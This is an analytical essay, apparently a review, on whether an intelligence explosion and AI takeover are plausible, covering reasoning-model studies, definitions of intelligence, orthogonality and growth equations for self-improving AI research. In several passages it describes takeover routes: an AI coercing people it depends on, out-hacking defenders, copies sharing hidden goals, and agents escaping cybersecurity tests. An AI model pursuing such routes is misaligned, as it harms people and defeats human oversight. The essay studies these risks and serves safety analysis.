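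Even if every replication succeeded, the Woolley study that Evans and colleagues cite would not be enough to support their argument. Woolley compared groups with other groups, not with people working alone, so the study can't show that groups are more intelligent than individuals. Evans and colleagues also argue that intelligence is not a single quantity, but *c*, if it is real, is a single number that ranks groups from less to more intelligent.

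### Conversations inside reasoning models

The newest evidence comes from AI reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. This working often reads like an argument between several people. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) suggest that this is partly why the models are good at hard problems. Evans and Agüera y Arcas co-wrote the study, and their essay depends heavily on it.

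Kim and colleagues gave 8,262 problems in mathematics, science, logic and following instructions to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. For comparison, they gave the same problems to four ordinary models, including one closely related to each reasoning model. Another AI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then read the working and counted four kinds of conversational behavior:

- asking a question and answering it
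- shifting to a different viewpoint
- conflict between viewpoints
- reconciling them

The reasoning models did much more of this. Compared with a related non-reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely to ask and answer questions, 21 points more likely to shift viewpoint and 19 points more likely to reconcile viewpoints. These figures are adjusted for the length of the reasoning, since longer texts tend to contain more of these behaviors. The behaviors were also more common on harder problems.

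Gemini also estimated how many viewpoints each piece of working contained and assigned each a personality and an area of expertise. It found five in the working for a chemistry problem, including a skeptic who kept rechecking assumptions. An online commentary, *a closer look at the societies of thought paper*, estimates from the study's charts that the reasoning models averaged 2.9 viewpoints and the other models 1.4.

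To check whether Gemini could do this reliably, Kim and colleagues gave it transcripts of 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated at 0.86 with the real numbers. It assigned words to the right speaker 82% of the time when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. This is good evidence that Gemini can tell real people apart, but a model's reasoning has no list of speakers to check against, so a "viewpoint" found there could be just a change of tone.

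Kim and colleagues next tested whether conversation actually improves reasoning. They used a smaller model that its developers had trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. With a tool called a sparse autoencoder, they split the model's internal activity into 32,768 patterns, each of which tends to appear in a certain kind of text. They picked one that appears with expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!", usually in conversations. They then strengthened this pattern while the model worked on 1,024 puzzles from a game called Countdown. In one puzzle, the player has to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

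Strengthening the surprise pattern doubled the model's accuracy, from 27.1% to 54.8%. Pushing it in the opposite direction reduced accuracy to 23.8%. Strengthening random conversational patterns raised accuracy only about four percentage points more than strengthening random patterns of other kinds. So most of the gain seems to be specific to the surprise pattern rather than due to conversation in general.

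Disagreement within the model's working can't fully explain the changes in accuracy. Strengthening the pattern added about 1.2 shifts of viewpoint and 1.1 conflicts per puzzle, and accuracy rose by nearly 28 points. Reversing the pattern removed a similar amount of disagreement, about 1.0 shifts and 1.3 conflicts per puzzle, but accuracy fell by only 3 points.

The improvement might come simply from more checking. The strengthened model compared its result with the target nearly six more times per puzzle, while the reversed one did so only about two fewer times. But in the study's statistical analysis, checking and similar habits account for only about a fifth of the improvement. The pattern might also affect conversation and accuracy separately, without one causing the other, as the online commentary points out.

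A training experiment gives better evidence. Kim and colleagues rewarded a small model for solving Countdown puzzles and for putting its answers in the right format. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%. During training, its reasoning also came to include more questions to itself and more conflicts between viewpoints, though nothing in the reward favored conversation. But it hardly ever reconciled the viewpoints, so the reasoning resembled a series of competing attempts more than a productive discussion.

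They also prepared two versions of the model before this training. One learned from dialogues about Countdown puzzles, and the other from monologues that reached correct answers to the same puzzles. After 40 steps of training, the dialogue version was right 38% of the time and the monologue version 28%, but the two ended up with similar accuracy. In a second small model, the gap was larger and lasted longer. After 150 steps, the dialogue version scored 40% and the monologue version 18%.

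This comparison is mostly fair, because the puzzles and final answers were the same. But the dialogues showed characters questioning and correcting each other, and a single voice that made and corrected the same mistakes might have worked as well. Kim and colleagues also found that learning from Countdown dialogues helped a model learn to spot false political headlines. Here they compared it only with a model that had no such preparation, so the improvement could have come from the preparation rather than its conversational form.

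Evans and colleagues claim more than these results support when they say that conversational structure "causally accounts" for the accuracy advantage of models such as DeepSeek-R1. The study's estimate is that social behavior accounts for a little over 20% of that advantage, and it comes from a statistical analysis that can't prove causation. The experiments that changed models' behavior used much smaller models, mostly on arithmetic puzzles.

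The study also doesn't show that there are several minds inside a model. According to the online commentary, the model may instead have learned that certain phrases are useful for reasoning, or it may be combining several hypotheses in a way that happens to read like a conversation. Kim and colleagues explicitly take no side.

The experiment supports the claim that reasoning works better with several viewpoints. But a single model produced all of those viewpoints, so the result supports the case that one AI could take over at least as much as the case that intelligence has to be social. Whether one model's viewpoints can replace disagreement between people who know different things is a separate question.

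### Does an AI need society in order to act?

Chalmers suggested developing AI inside a simulated world so that it couldn't escape before people knew it was safe. In *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen objects that intelligence can't develop in a closed system, because it depends on constant, detailed interaction with the outside world. He expects superhuman intelligence to emerge only from a network of people, computers and other technologies, which he calls the "Global Brain".

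The first part is a good objection to an AI that improves itself by thought alone. Nobody could discover a new drug just by reasoning, without ever interacting with the world. But an AI could need to interact with the world without needing society. A robot can run experiments in a laboratory with nobody else in the building, and today's AI agents run programs, search the internet and learn from the results. Heylighen's argument suggests that a powerful AI would need sensors, experiments and feedback, but a further argument is needed to show that it would need people as partners.

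At present an AI does need people for practical reasons, because they build the chips, run the power stations and deliver the equipment. Hanson made a similar point about a project that tries to outgrow the economy it buys from. Evans and colleagues expect the dependence to go both ways, in "centaurs" that combine people and AI. One person might direct many agents, or one AI might serve many people. An agent with a hard problem could also make copies of itself, give each a different part of the problem and combine their answers.

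This plausibly describes how companies already use AI, but it is a forecast, not evidence that AI will always need human partners. Someone can also control the people they depend on. A dictator can't grow all the food or guard every building, but stays in power because enough people obey. An AI that could pay, persuade or threaten people might get the help it needed without sharing any decisions with them.

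### What follows for policy

Evans and colleagues think the fear of one giant mind leads to policies "aimed at preventing a technology that may never exist". They would rather governments worked on rules and institutions for a mixed society of people and AI agents.

Evans and colleagues argue that today's main method of making AI behave well, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is too much like a parent correcting a child. People judge a model's answers, and developers train it to give more of the kind those people prefer. The researchers doubt that this can work for billions of agents. They want AI societies to have something like courts and markets, with clear roles and rules, because human societies don't rely on everyone being virtuous. Governments would have their own AI systems to check those of companies. A labor department's AI might examine a company's hiring system for discrimination,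 for instance, and a court's AI might check whether another part of government was following the constitution.

This would be useful whether or not a single AI could take over. The main difficulty is making the AI systems independent of one another. Evans and colleagues say that a courtroom works because it has well-defined roles, regardless of who fills them. But a trial would be worthless if one person were the judge, both lawyers and the whole jury. If most AI agents are copies of a few models, they may share the same blind spots, or even the same hidden goals. Evans and colleagues want the government's systems to have distinct values, which would help, but somebody would have to check that the differences were real.

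Having many agents also doesn't make them safe. The OpenAI agents that broke out of their cybersecurity tests were a society, and their social organisation was part of the problem. A company could run a million AI researchers that argued with each other but that all had the same owner, or the same goal that nobody intended.

A lone superintelligence "may never exist," but that is a weak reason to stop preparing for one. Governments stockpile vaccines against pandemics that may never happen, and the sensible amount of preparation depends on how likely the disaster is, how bad it would be and what the preparation costs. Evans and colleagues don't estimate any of these. Their argument is stronger if money and attention spent on a lone superintelligence leave too little for the systems people already use. But some policies would help with both a lone superintelligence and a society of agents.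 If companies had to tell regulators when they use large numbers of AI agents to build new models, the government would have some warning of a runaway system and would also know where the new society of agents was growing.

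## Does the explosion argument need one unbounded measure of intelligence?

An intelligence explosion needs some ability that helps to produce more of itself. An AI that is good at AI research can build one that is better at it, whether or not anyone calls that ability "intelligence". The takeover argument also needs other abilities, such as planning, persuasion and engineering, to improve along with it. Neither claim requires a single number that ranks every mind, or an ability that can increase forever. So the argument could still work even if the critics are right that intelligence has many sides and definite limits. It would be weaker if research ability could improve greatly without the others, or if the limits were close to the human level.

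### What the defenders mean by intelligence

Marcus Hutter (2012) notes in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that Chalmers avoided defining intelligence by arguing from abilities that might explode and increase intelligence as they did. Chalmers's list of things that could go wrong includes "correlation obstacles", where the self-improving capacity might grow without a matching growth in the capacities people care about.

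Yudkowsky defined intelligence in 2008 as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Optimization means steering the world towards outcomes that rank high in the optimizer's preferences, and Yudkowsky measured it in bits. Finding the best of 1,024 possible designs counts as 10 bits, because halving 1,024 ten times leaves one. "Efficient" means using few resources, and "cross-domain" excludes specialists. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but people can learn to build both. This measure has a ceiling whenever the number of possible outcomes is finite. With 1,024 designs, the most anyone can score is 10 bits. The definition also doesn't specify how much each domain should count.

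Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Hutter proposed the definition that comes closest to the one the critics attack. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, which could be a person, an animal or a program, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
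- μ is an environment, which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. The rewards define the goal.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
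- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.

An environment that takes 3 bits to describe has a weight of 1/8, so an agent that earns a reward of 0.8 there adds 0.1 to its score. An environment that takes 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, so even perfect performance adds less than 0.001. Simple environments count the most, and Deep Blue fails at tasks that even a very basic learning program could handle, so it gets a very low score.

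This measure gives every possible mind a single number, which Legg and Hutter see as an advantage. But the number can't exceed 1. The highest score belongs to AIXI, an imaginary agent that considers every environment it might be in and always picks the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI or calculate an agent's exact score, because no program can work out K for every environment.

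The score also depends on the choice of reference machine, the simple computer that runs the programs whose lengths K measures. A different machine gives the environments different weights, which can change how two agents rank. Legg and Hutter expect this to matter little for highly intelligent agents if the machine is simple, but admit they have no elegant solution. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) cites a stronger result, that a suitable choice of machine can make any agent optimal. So somebody still has to choose the weights even with the most mathematical definition, as with the tests of mathematics, persuasion and planning.

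Bostrom's definition needs no weights. He calls an intellect superintelligent if it "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". A mind can meet this standard by being better at nearly everything, even if nobody can combine its abilities into one score. Bostrom then describes three forms of superintelligence:

- Speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster.
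- Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing mind or organisation.
- Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and much cleverer.

These three kinds of advantage can't obviously be ranked on a single scale. A million ordinary researchers would do better than a single brilliant one at some jobs and worse at others. Bostrom argues that a system with any one of the three could eventually develop the technology to create the other two. The takeover argument depends more on this claim than on any scale of intelligence, because the claim is supposed to explain how an AI with one kind of advantage would get the rest. But the claim is a prediction about technology, so no definition of intelligence can establish it.

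### Can intelligence explode if it has a maximum?

Hutter, who invented AIXI, considers whether an intelligence explosion could happen if AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible. He distinguishes an "intelligence explosion", a rapid rise far beyond the human level, from an "intelligence singularity", which is infinite intelligence in finite time. A maximum rules out a singularity on any scale where that maximum is a finite number, but an explosion only requires the maximum to be far enough above the human level.

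The room for improvement depends on the task. If tic-tac-toe were the only activity, a child could reach maximum intelligence, and a faster computer could do no better. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it would take an astronomical amount of computing, so players can keep improving without reaching it. The real world is far more complex than chess. Hutter sees no good argument that people are already close to the best possible at achieving their goals, though he can't rule it out.

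Even a small gain in intelligence near the top of the scale could matter. Hutter points out that split seconds often decide winner-take-all sporting events. A slightly better AI might similarly win most of its contests with a slightly worse one. He calls this a weak analogy, and it is, because the losing AI, unlike a losing athlete, could still call the police or switch off the winner's power supply.

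Hutter also separates intelligence from speed. He considers a simulated society running on faster and faster computers. If everything in the simulation speeds up equally, the only change its inhabitants will notice is that the outside world seems to slow down. People outside will see the inhabitants speed up until their activity is too fast to follow. Eventually it may look like random noise, because perfectly compressed information looks random to anyone who can't decode it. Neither group would experience an intelligence explosion.

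If the society uses its extra computers to create more inhabitants, each one still has the same limited computing power. The society as a whole might become much more intelligent, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but Hutter doubts that adding inhabitants would keep raising its intelligence indefinitely. He also thinks an explosion is implausible if the computers never improve, even with better algorithms. This claim seriously challenges the software explosion that Chan and colleagues describe, but Hutter gives little argument for it, and algorithms have improved a great deal since 2012.

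Whether speed counts as intelligence hardly matters for a takeover. A simulated society that did a century of ordinary engineering in a week would have an enormous advantage over everyone outside it, even if its members were no cleverer than we are. Hutter also considers a single agent that speeds up while its surroundings don't. It can think longer about each observation and make better decisions, but there is probably a limit to what anyone can do with limited information.

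### Does the argument use the word in two senses?

The case for a hostile takeover usually adds what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A superintelligent AI might therefore have no goal except making paperclips. The standard argument then has two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect that people couldn't control, and it could have almost any goal. The argument concludes that such an AI could wipe out humanity.

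Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept both premises but say that "intelligence" means something different in each. The premise about control refers to general intelligence, the kind people have but at a higher level, while the premise about goals refers to instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding the means to a given end. People can also ask whether their goals are worth pursuing, and sometimes change them. A mind with greater general intelligence should be able to do this too, so it might not keep a silly goal. A mind with only instrumental intelligence would keep its goal, but it might be no more dangerous than a program that can only play chess.

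Defenders often reply that a chess program might seize the electricity supply so that it could win more games. Müller and Cannon answer that such a program is already reasoning about more than chess, and they see no reason why it would stop before considering whether winning at chess is worth it. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to follow orders, with a general, who also has to decide which battles matter. They argue that if an AI can think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent at Go, it should also be able to think that some things are more important than Go.

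In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström agrees that an AI could wonder whether to change its goal, but doubts that it would act on the thought. He explains that the AI needs some standard for comparing goals, and the only one it has is its current goal. An AI that wants paperclips will therefore ask which choice leads to more paperclips, and the answer will nearly always be to keep wanting them. It might change its goal if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it did, but even then it would be acting for the sake of paperclips. Häggström concludes that all of this reasoning is instrumental, so both premises can use the word "intelligence" in the same sense.

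He admits that this argument is partly circular, because it assumes that a mind can have a fixed final goal. It would also fail if there were objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover and feel compelled to follow. Häggström doubts this but gives it some probability, which lowers the risk without removing it.

Häggström's reply shows that the argument doesn't simply rely on two meanings of "intelligence". An AI could be good at almost everything and still never revise its goals. But he doesn't show that real AI systems will be like this. People seem to have many loosely held goals instead of one fixed goal, and systems that learn from human writing might too. Even if an AI did revise its goals, the new ones could be worse.

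The dispute is about what a very capable AI would want, so it has little effect on the argument for an explosion. An AI could get better at AI research whether or not it ever questioned its goals. Häggström's definition of intelligence is more useful here. He treats intelligence as having many dimensions, and says an agent becomes more intelligent when it improves on at least one and gets worse on none. This lets people call an AI "more intelligent" without measuring intelligence on a single scale. But by this definition, an AI that became vastly better at mathematics and slightly worse at judging people would be neither more nor less intelligent than before.

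### What changes with the scale

Even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems, they would still have to choose a numerical scale. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord shows how much this choice matters. As with chess ratings, the same progress can look steady on one scale and exponential on another. For example, if an AI's score grows tenfold every year, its base-10 logarithm rises by one point a year.

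But if a score passes every finite level before a certain date, its logarithm does too. Ord calls two measures "similar" if neither can grow without limit unless the other does, so either one will show whether growth is heading for infinity.

Some natural measures are not similar. Suppose an AI's reliability on a set of tasks rises by one percentage point a day for 100 days. Engineers could also report the average number of tasks per failure, which is 1 divided by the failure rate.

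| Day | Reliability | Average tasks per failure | Logarithm of tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| 50 | 50% | 2 | 0.3 |
| 90 | 90% | 10 | 1 |
| 99 | 99% | 100 | 2 |
| 100 | 100% | infinite | infinite |

On day 100, reliability reaches 100%, so the number of tasks per failure and its logarithm both go to infinity. This only means that the AI has stopped making mistakes on these tasks. Hutter uses the same calculation for a chess program that gets steadily closer to perfect play, and says the infinity probably wouldn't correspond to a real explosion.

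Physicists met this problem in Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole, in which a quantity becomes infinite at the event horizon, the boundary past which nothing can escape. It took them decades to establish that this infinity, unlike the one at the black hole's centre, came from the choice of coordinates.

The same caution applies to METR's time horizon, a widely used measure of the longest tasks an AI can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take a skilled person. Ord points out that an infinite time horizon would mean only that the AI could do tasks of any length of the kind tested. It might still be unable to learn on the job or come up with original ideas.

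An explosion doesn't depend on finding the right scale, because intelligence is only an intermediate step in the loop. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Suppose that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises an AI's ability score by 2%, and each 1% increase in the score adds 0.4% to research effort. The efficiency gain then adds about 0.8% to research effort. If researchers square all the ability scores, the same gain raises the score by about 4%, but each 1% increase in the score adds only 0.2% to research effort, so the total is still about 0.8%. Cunningham and colleagues note that, for this reason, the strength of their feedback loop doesn't depend on how they scale ability.

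Other economists leave intelligence out of their models. They assume that AI can already do research as well as people, then model how many AI researchers a fixed set of chips can run. If better algorithms halve the computing power each one needs, the same chips can run twice as many. Ord thinks "labour explosion" is a better name for this. The approach may understate the possible speed, because the AIs could also make themselves cleverer, but it doesn't explain what the extra intelligence would let them do.

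### How high are the ceilings?

Hardly anyone who uses models with infinite growth expects an AI to become infinitely capable. They expect the model to be useful for a while and then break down. Ord lists several ceilings that could stop the growth:

- **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world. It couldn't predict every chaotic system, and it could lose a game that started unfairly. A chess player with only a king can't win, however clever the player is.
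- **Resources.** The solar system has one star out of about 200 billion in the galaxy, and spreading to others would be slow.
- **The kind of hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than the best possible computer.
- **The kind of algorithm.** The best possible neural network may be far less capable than some other kind of program with the same computing power.
- **Training data.** The available data may lack what an AI needs to learn certain skills, especially where people's knowledge is hard to put into words or depends on the situation.
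- **The starting system.** Improvement could stall early because of some weakness in the AI that began the process.

The ceilings on intelligence and resources are probably far above the human level for most kinds of work. No human researcher is close to a perfect reasoner, and a human brain uses only a tiny fraction of the sun's energy. The other ceilings could be much lower. Nobody knows how good the best neural network could be, and a weakness in the starting system could stop progress at almost any level.

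AI could far exceed human ability even if its own ability had a limit. Suppose an AI company's research output could grow to at most a thousand times what its human staff could do. People would be far behind by the time growth stopped. A limit protects people only if it is low, and showing that a limit exists doesn't establish how high it is.

Different abilities may also have different ceilings. Developers can produce plenty of data for mathematics, for instance, but they have much less on how to hold together a coalition of politicians who distrust each other. Ord warns that discussions of self-improvement sometimes assume it ends only in near-perfect rationality. An explosion could stop well before that, and different explosions could stop at different levels.

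### Do AI abilities rise together?

Researchers have looked for something like *g* in language models by treating each model as if it were a person taking the tests. David Ilić (2023) analysed 1,232 models from one public leaderboard and 88 from another, and found one general factor that accounted for 85% of the variation in their scores. Ryan Burnell and colleagues (2023) studied 29 models on 27 tasks and found instead that three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling, explained the results better than one.

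Both results fit the claim that AI abilities mostly rise together, but neither explains why. If children aged 4 to 16 took tests in arithmetic, vocabulary and drawing, their scores would correlate strongly because older children are better at all three, even if talent for drawing had nothing to do with talent for arithmetic. Similarly, language models differ greatly in size and training, and the larger ones tend to be better at most things. Their developers also work on many abilities at once. The correlations could be much weaker in an AI that put all its effort into getting better at AI research.

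The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, assumes that one number is a reasonable summary. The research group Epoch AI gives each model an ability score, and gives each test a difficulty and a slope, which says how sharply results improve with ability. The predicted result is

predicted score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

where e is about 2.718. With a slope of 1, a model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. A model one point above it should score 73%, and a model two points above it 88%. Epoch chooses the abilities, difficulties and slopes that make the predictions fit the real results as closely as possible. Because many models have some tests in common, the index can compare an old model with a new one even if they never took the same test.

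The scale's units are a convention. Epoch set them by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 150, so the scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more intelligent.

The single number doesn't account for every result. If the formula predicts 73% for a model and it scores 60%, the 13-point gap may reflect a real weakness that the index doesn't capture. A 2025 Epoch essay, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, looked for patterns in what a single dimension leaves out and found a second one. It distinguished models that were good at acting as agents but weaker at vision and mathematics, as Anthropic's Claude models tended to be.

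The measured rate of AI progress also depends on the choice of tests. Anthropic's own capabilities index doesn't show the same trend as Epoch's. The writer Benjamin Todd couldn't get a clear explanation of the difference. His best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics has more influence on Epoch's at the high end. He would watch Anthropic's more closely because he thinks coding and agent skills matter more for starting a feedback loop. Both indexes are sensible, and which one is better depends on the question.

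Most of the tests have answers that a computer can check. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the change coming in April 2024. METR's time horizon began growing 40% faster that October. Around then, companies began to release reasoning models and to rely more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. But the evidence comes largely from programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

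Such a gap would not be surprising, since there is no automatic test for whether a ten-year strategy is wise. Ord suggests that even with unlimited computing power, progress could level off wherever there is no clear way to rate the results.

AI also lags in some abilities that can be checked automatically. In July 2026 Epoch released EBR-bench, which tests whether AI can get better at a complex board game by playing it repeatedly. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the first results suggest that AI struggles to learn from experience. A board game has clear rules and a winner, so the lack of an automatic check can't fully explain this weakness. The weakness matters for a takeover because an AI trying to outmanoeuvre governments would face situations that nobody had trained it for.

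### Research skill without the rest

The loop could therefore run on some abilities while others lag. This is why Cunningham and colleagues separate the "narrow" ability that helps AI research from the "broad" ability that matters to the economy. Better algorithms raise both, but only narrow ability helps find even better algorithms, so their condition for self-sustaining acceleration in algorithms doesn't include broad ability.

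Whether broad ability also accelerates depends on how much it keeps gaining from better algorithms. Suppose algorithmic efficiency doubles ten times, reaching 1,024 times its starting level. If narrow ability rises in proportion, it also increases 1,024-fold. If broad ability rises by only 0.1% for each 1% gain in efficiency, it only doubles. The company would then have a system that was far better at designing algorithms but only somewhat better at everything else.

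Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimization problems, while a shortage of data could slow AI's progress in practical skills. They imagine AI solving famous mathematical problems and computational chemistry yielding new materials while progress in messier fields remains slow.

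They admit that such a clean split is a strong simplification. Programming helps with AI research and is also very valuable economically. The same is true of some skills that would help in a takeover. Breaking into a computer system either works or doesn't, so an AI can practise it with automatic feedback. Attempts to win a general's trust or keep a conspiracy together take much longer to judge, and there are few chances to practise. A narrow explosion could therefore produce an AI that was extraordinarily good at hacking but much worse at using what it had stolen.

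Narrow progress could also turn into broad progress. An AI that was only trying to improve its test scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while people use it. That would remove one of the main reasons for the gap, because the AI could then pick up practical skills without large amounts of special training data. Bostrom's argument depends on this sort of discovery, because he assumes that an AI good enough at improving itself can acquire whatever other skills it lacks. The AI would still need experience of politics or war, and much of that experience comes only as fast as human events unfold.

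## Under what conditions does self-improvement run away?

An AI could get better at AI research and still see its progress fade. Whether the loop speeds up depends on how much each improvement helps with the next one, and on how long the next one takes. The simplest model of this is a single equation:

speed of improvement = k × A^p

- A is the level of AI technology, such as its algorithmic efficiency.
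- k sets the overall pace.
- p is the exponent, which says how strongly the present level of A affects the speed of further improvement.

Many writers call the exponent *r*, but Chan and colleagues use *r* for the returns to research effort, a related but different number. To avoid confusion, this section uses *p* for the exponent.

The speed of improvement is how much A gains in a year. If p is exactly 1, doubling A doubles the yearly gain, so A grows by the same percentage every year. If p is less than 1, doubling A less than doubles the gain, and percentage growth falls. If p is more than 1, percentage growth keeps rising and A passes every finite level before a fixed date, which is called singular growth.

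Suppose k is 1 per year and A starts at 1. Here is how A grows with three different exponents:

| Year | p = 0.8 | p = 1 | p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 20.1 | 97.7 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 54.6 | 3,125 |
| 4.5 | 24.8 | 90.0 | 100,000 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

The three curves are fairly close together after a year, but by year 5 one has reached 32 and another has gone to infinity.

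With an exponent of 1.2, the first doubling takes about 0.65 years, and each later one takes 87% as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into five years, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on add up to 1. With an exponent of 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, so the total time grows without limit.

In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), the roboticist Hans Moravec worked out the exact solution for exponents above 1. An exponent of 1.2 gives A = (5 ÷ (5 − t))^5, where t is the number of years, so A becomes infinite at year 5, when the denominator reaches zero. Moravec was surprised that an exponent of only 2 was enough for a singularity. Any exponent above 1 is enough, but a smaller one takes longer. With an exponent of 1.01, A becomes infinite in year 100.

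Progress continues even when the exponent is below 1. With an exponent of 0.8, A reaches 3,125 in year 20, a level the runaway version reaches in year 4. Ord points out that diminishing returns can never completely halt progress in equations of this form. But that result comes from the choice of formula, and a real technology could still reach a limit.

### Replacing human researchers with AI

To say anything about the exponent, a model needs some account of how research works. Several recent models of AI research start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technological progress in general:

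speed of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

- δ (delta) is how productive each researcher is.
- L is the number of researchers.
- λ (lambda) accounts for crowding. It is at most 1. If it is lower than 1, twice as many researchers make less than twice as much progress, because they duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating.
- β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. The higher it is, the more past progress slows down percentage growth.

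Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4. Doubling the number of researchers then makes progress about 1.5 times as fast. If A doubles while the number of researchers stays the same, percentage growth falls by about a quarter. To keep percentage growth steady, a company would need about 59% more researchers every time A doubled. Jones suggested that economies had done something like this because better technology supported a larger population, which included more researchers.

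AI could provide the extra researchers much faster. If AI can do research as well as people, the number of AI researchers depends on how much computing power the company has for running them, C, and how efficiently they use it:

L = C × A

Putting C × A in place of L in Jones's equation gives

speed of improvement = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1 − β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If the company's computing power stays fixed, δ × C^λ is constant and plays the role of k. The exponent is 1 + λ − β, so growth runs away whenever λ is greater than β.

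In the hiring example, every time A doubles, the company gets 100% more AI researchers but needs only 59% more to keep growth steady, so growth accelerates. If λ were 0.4 and β were 0.6, it would need 183% more, and growth would slow. The exponents in these two cases are 1.2 and 0.8. If k is again 1, A goes to infinity at year 5 in the first case but has reached only 32 by then in the second.

Chan and colleagues' *r* is λ divided by β, which is 1.5 in the first case and about 0.67 in the second. This ratio determines whether growth runs away, but not how soon. If λ were 0.9 and β were 0.6, the ratio would still be 1.5, but the exponent would be 1.3 and growth would become infinite after about three years and four months.

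Extra chips also affect the timing. With λ at 0.6, ten times the computing power makes k about four times as large, which brings the infinity forward from year 5 to about month 15. But a one-time increase in chips can't turn a fading loop into a runaway one, because the exponent stays the same.

This model assumes that AI does all the research. While people still do part of it, doubling AI's efficiency doesn't double the workforce. The model also assumes that adding AI researchers works much like adding human ones. If copies of one AI think too much alike, as Salvaggio argues, they will duplicate one another's work more than people do. λ would then be lower for AI than for people, and estimates based on human research would overstate the chance of an explosion.

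### When something else runs short

λ and β are usually fixed in Jones's model. Cunningham and colleagues use a version in which the strength of each part of the loop can change. They measure this strength as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same.

Besides making AI more capable, better algorithms have a direct effect on further progress, because past discoveries can make the next ones easier or harder to find. Progress keeps accelerating without any growth in outside inputs if

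direct effect + (effect of algorithms on ability × effect of ability on speed of improvement) > 1

Suppose a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency directly makes further improvement 0.6% faster, as in Jones's equation when β is 0.4. Suppose it also raises AI's ability by 2%, and that each 1% increase in ability makes improvement 0.3% faster. The total speedup is then 0.6% + 2 × 0.3% = 1.2%. Because this is above 1%, the percentage growth rate rises over time. If the total were exactly 1%, the growth rate would stay constant, and if it were lower, the growth rate would fall.

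A scarce input can pull the total below 1. Suppose a research project takes 100 days: 80 days of thinking and programming, and 20 days of waiting for experiments. If AI doubles the speed of thinking and programming, the project takes 60 days, so research is 67% faster. The next three doublings speed it up by a further 50%, 33% and 20%. Each doubling helps less than the one before because the experiments still take 20 days. If the 0.3 in the earlier example fell to 0.15 for this reason, the total would be 0.9 and the acceleration would end.

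Human judgement could be scarce in the same way if AI could do everything in research except choose which ideas to pursue. A shortage of chips for running AI researchers would also limit how much their ability helped. Shortages of data or computing power for training would weaken the loop at an earlier step, because better algorithms would no longer make AI much more capable.

Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of the last problem. Suppose A measures the quality of an AI's algorithms, T measures the computing power for training, and the AI's ability is T multiplied by whichever of A and T is smaller. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles ability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing, because the company doesn't have enough computing power to take advantage of the better algorithms.

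Real AI research is probably less extreme, but Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithmic progress had helped large training runs much more than small ones. That may be because good algorithms need a lot of computing power. Or developers may have looked for methods that suit large runs because they expected to have more chips every year. If the second explanation is right, a company short of chips could look for different methods, and the shortage would matter less.

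Progress could also come in spurts, with the condition for acceleration holding at some times and not at others. AI will probably help more with work that is quick to check, such as making existing models run faster, than with designing a new kind of network. Progress might speed up while AI improves the easy parts, then stall until it can also improve the hard ones.

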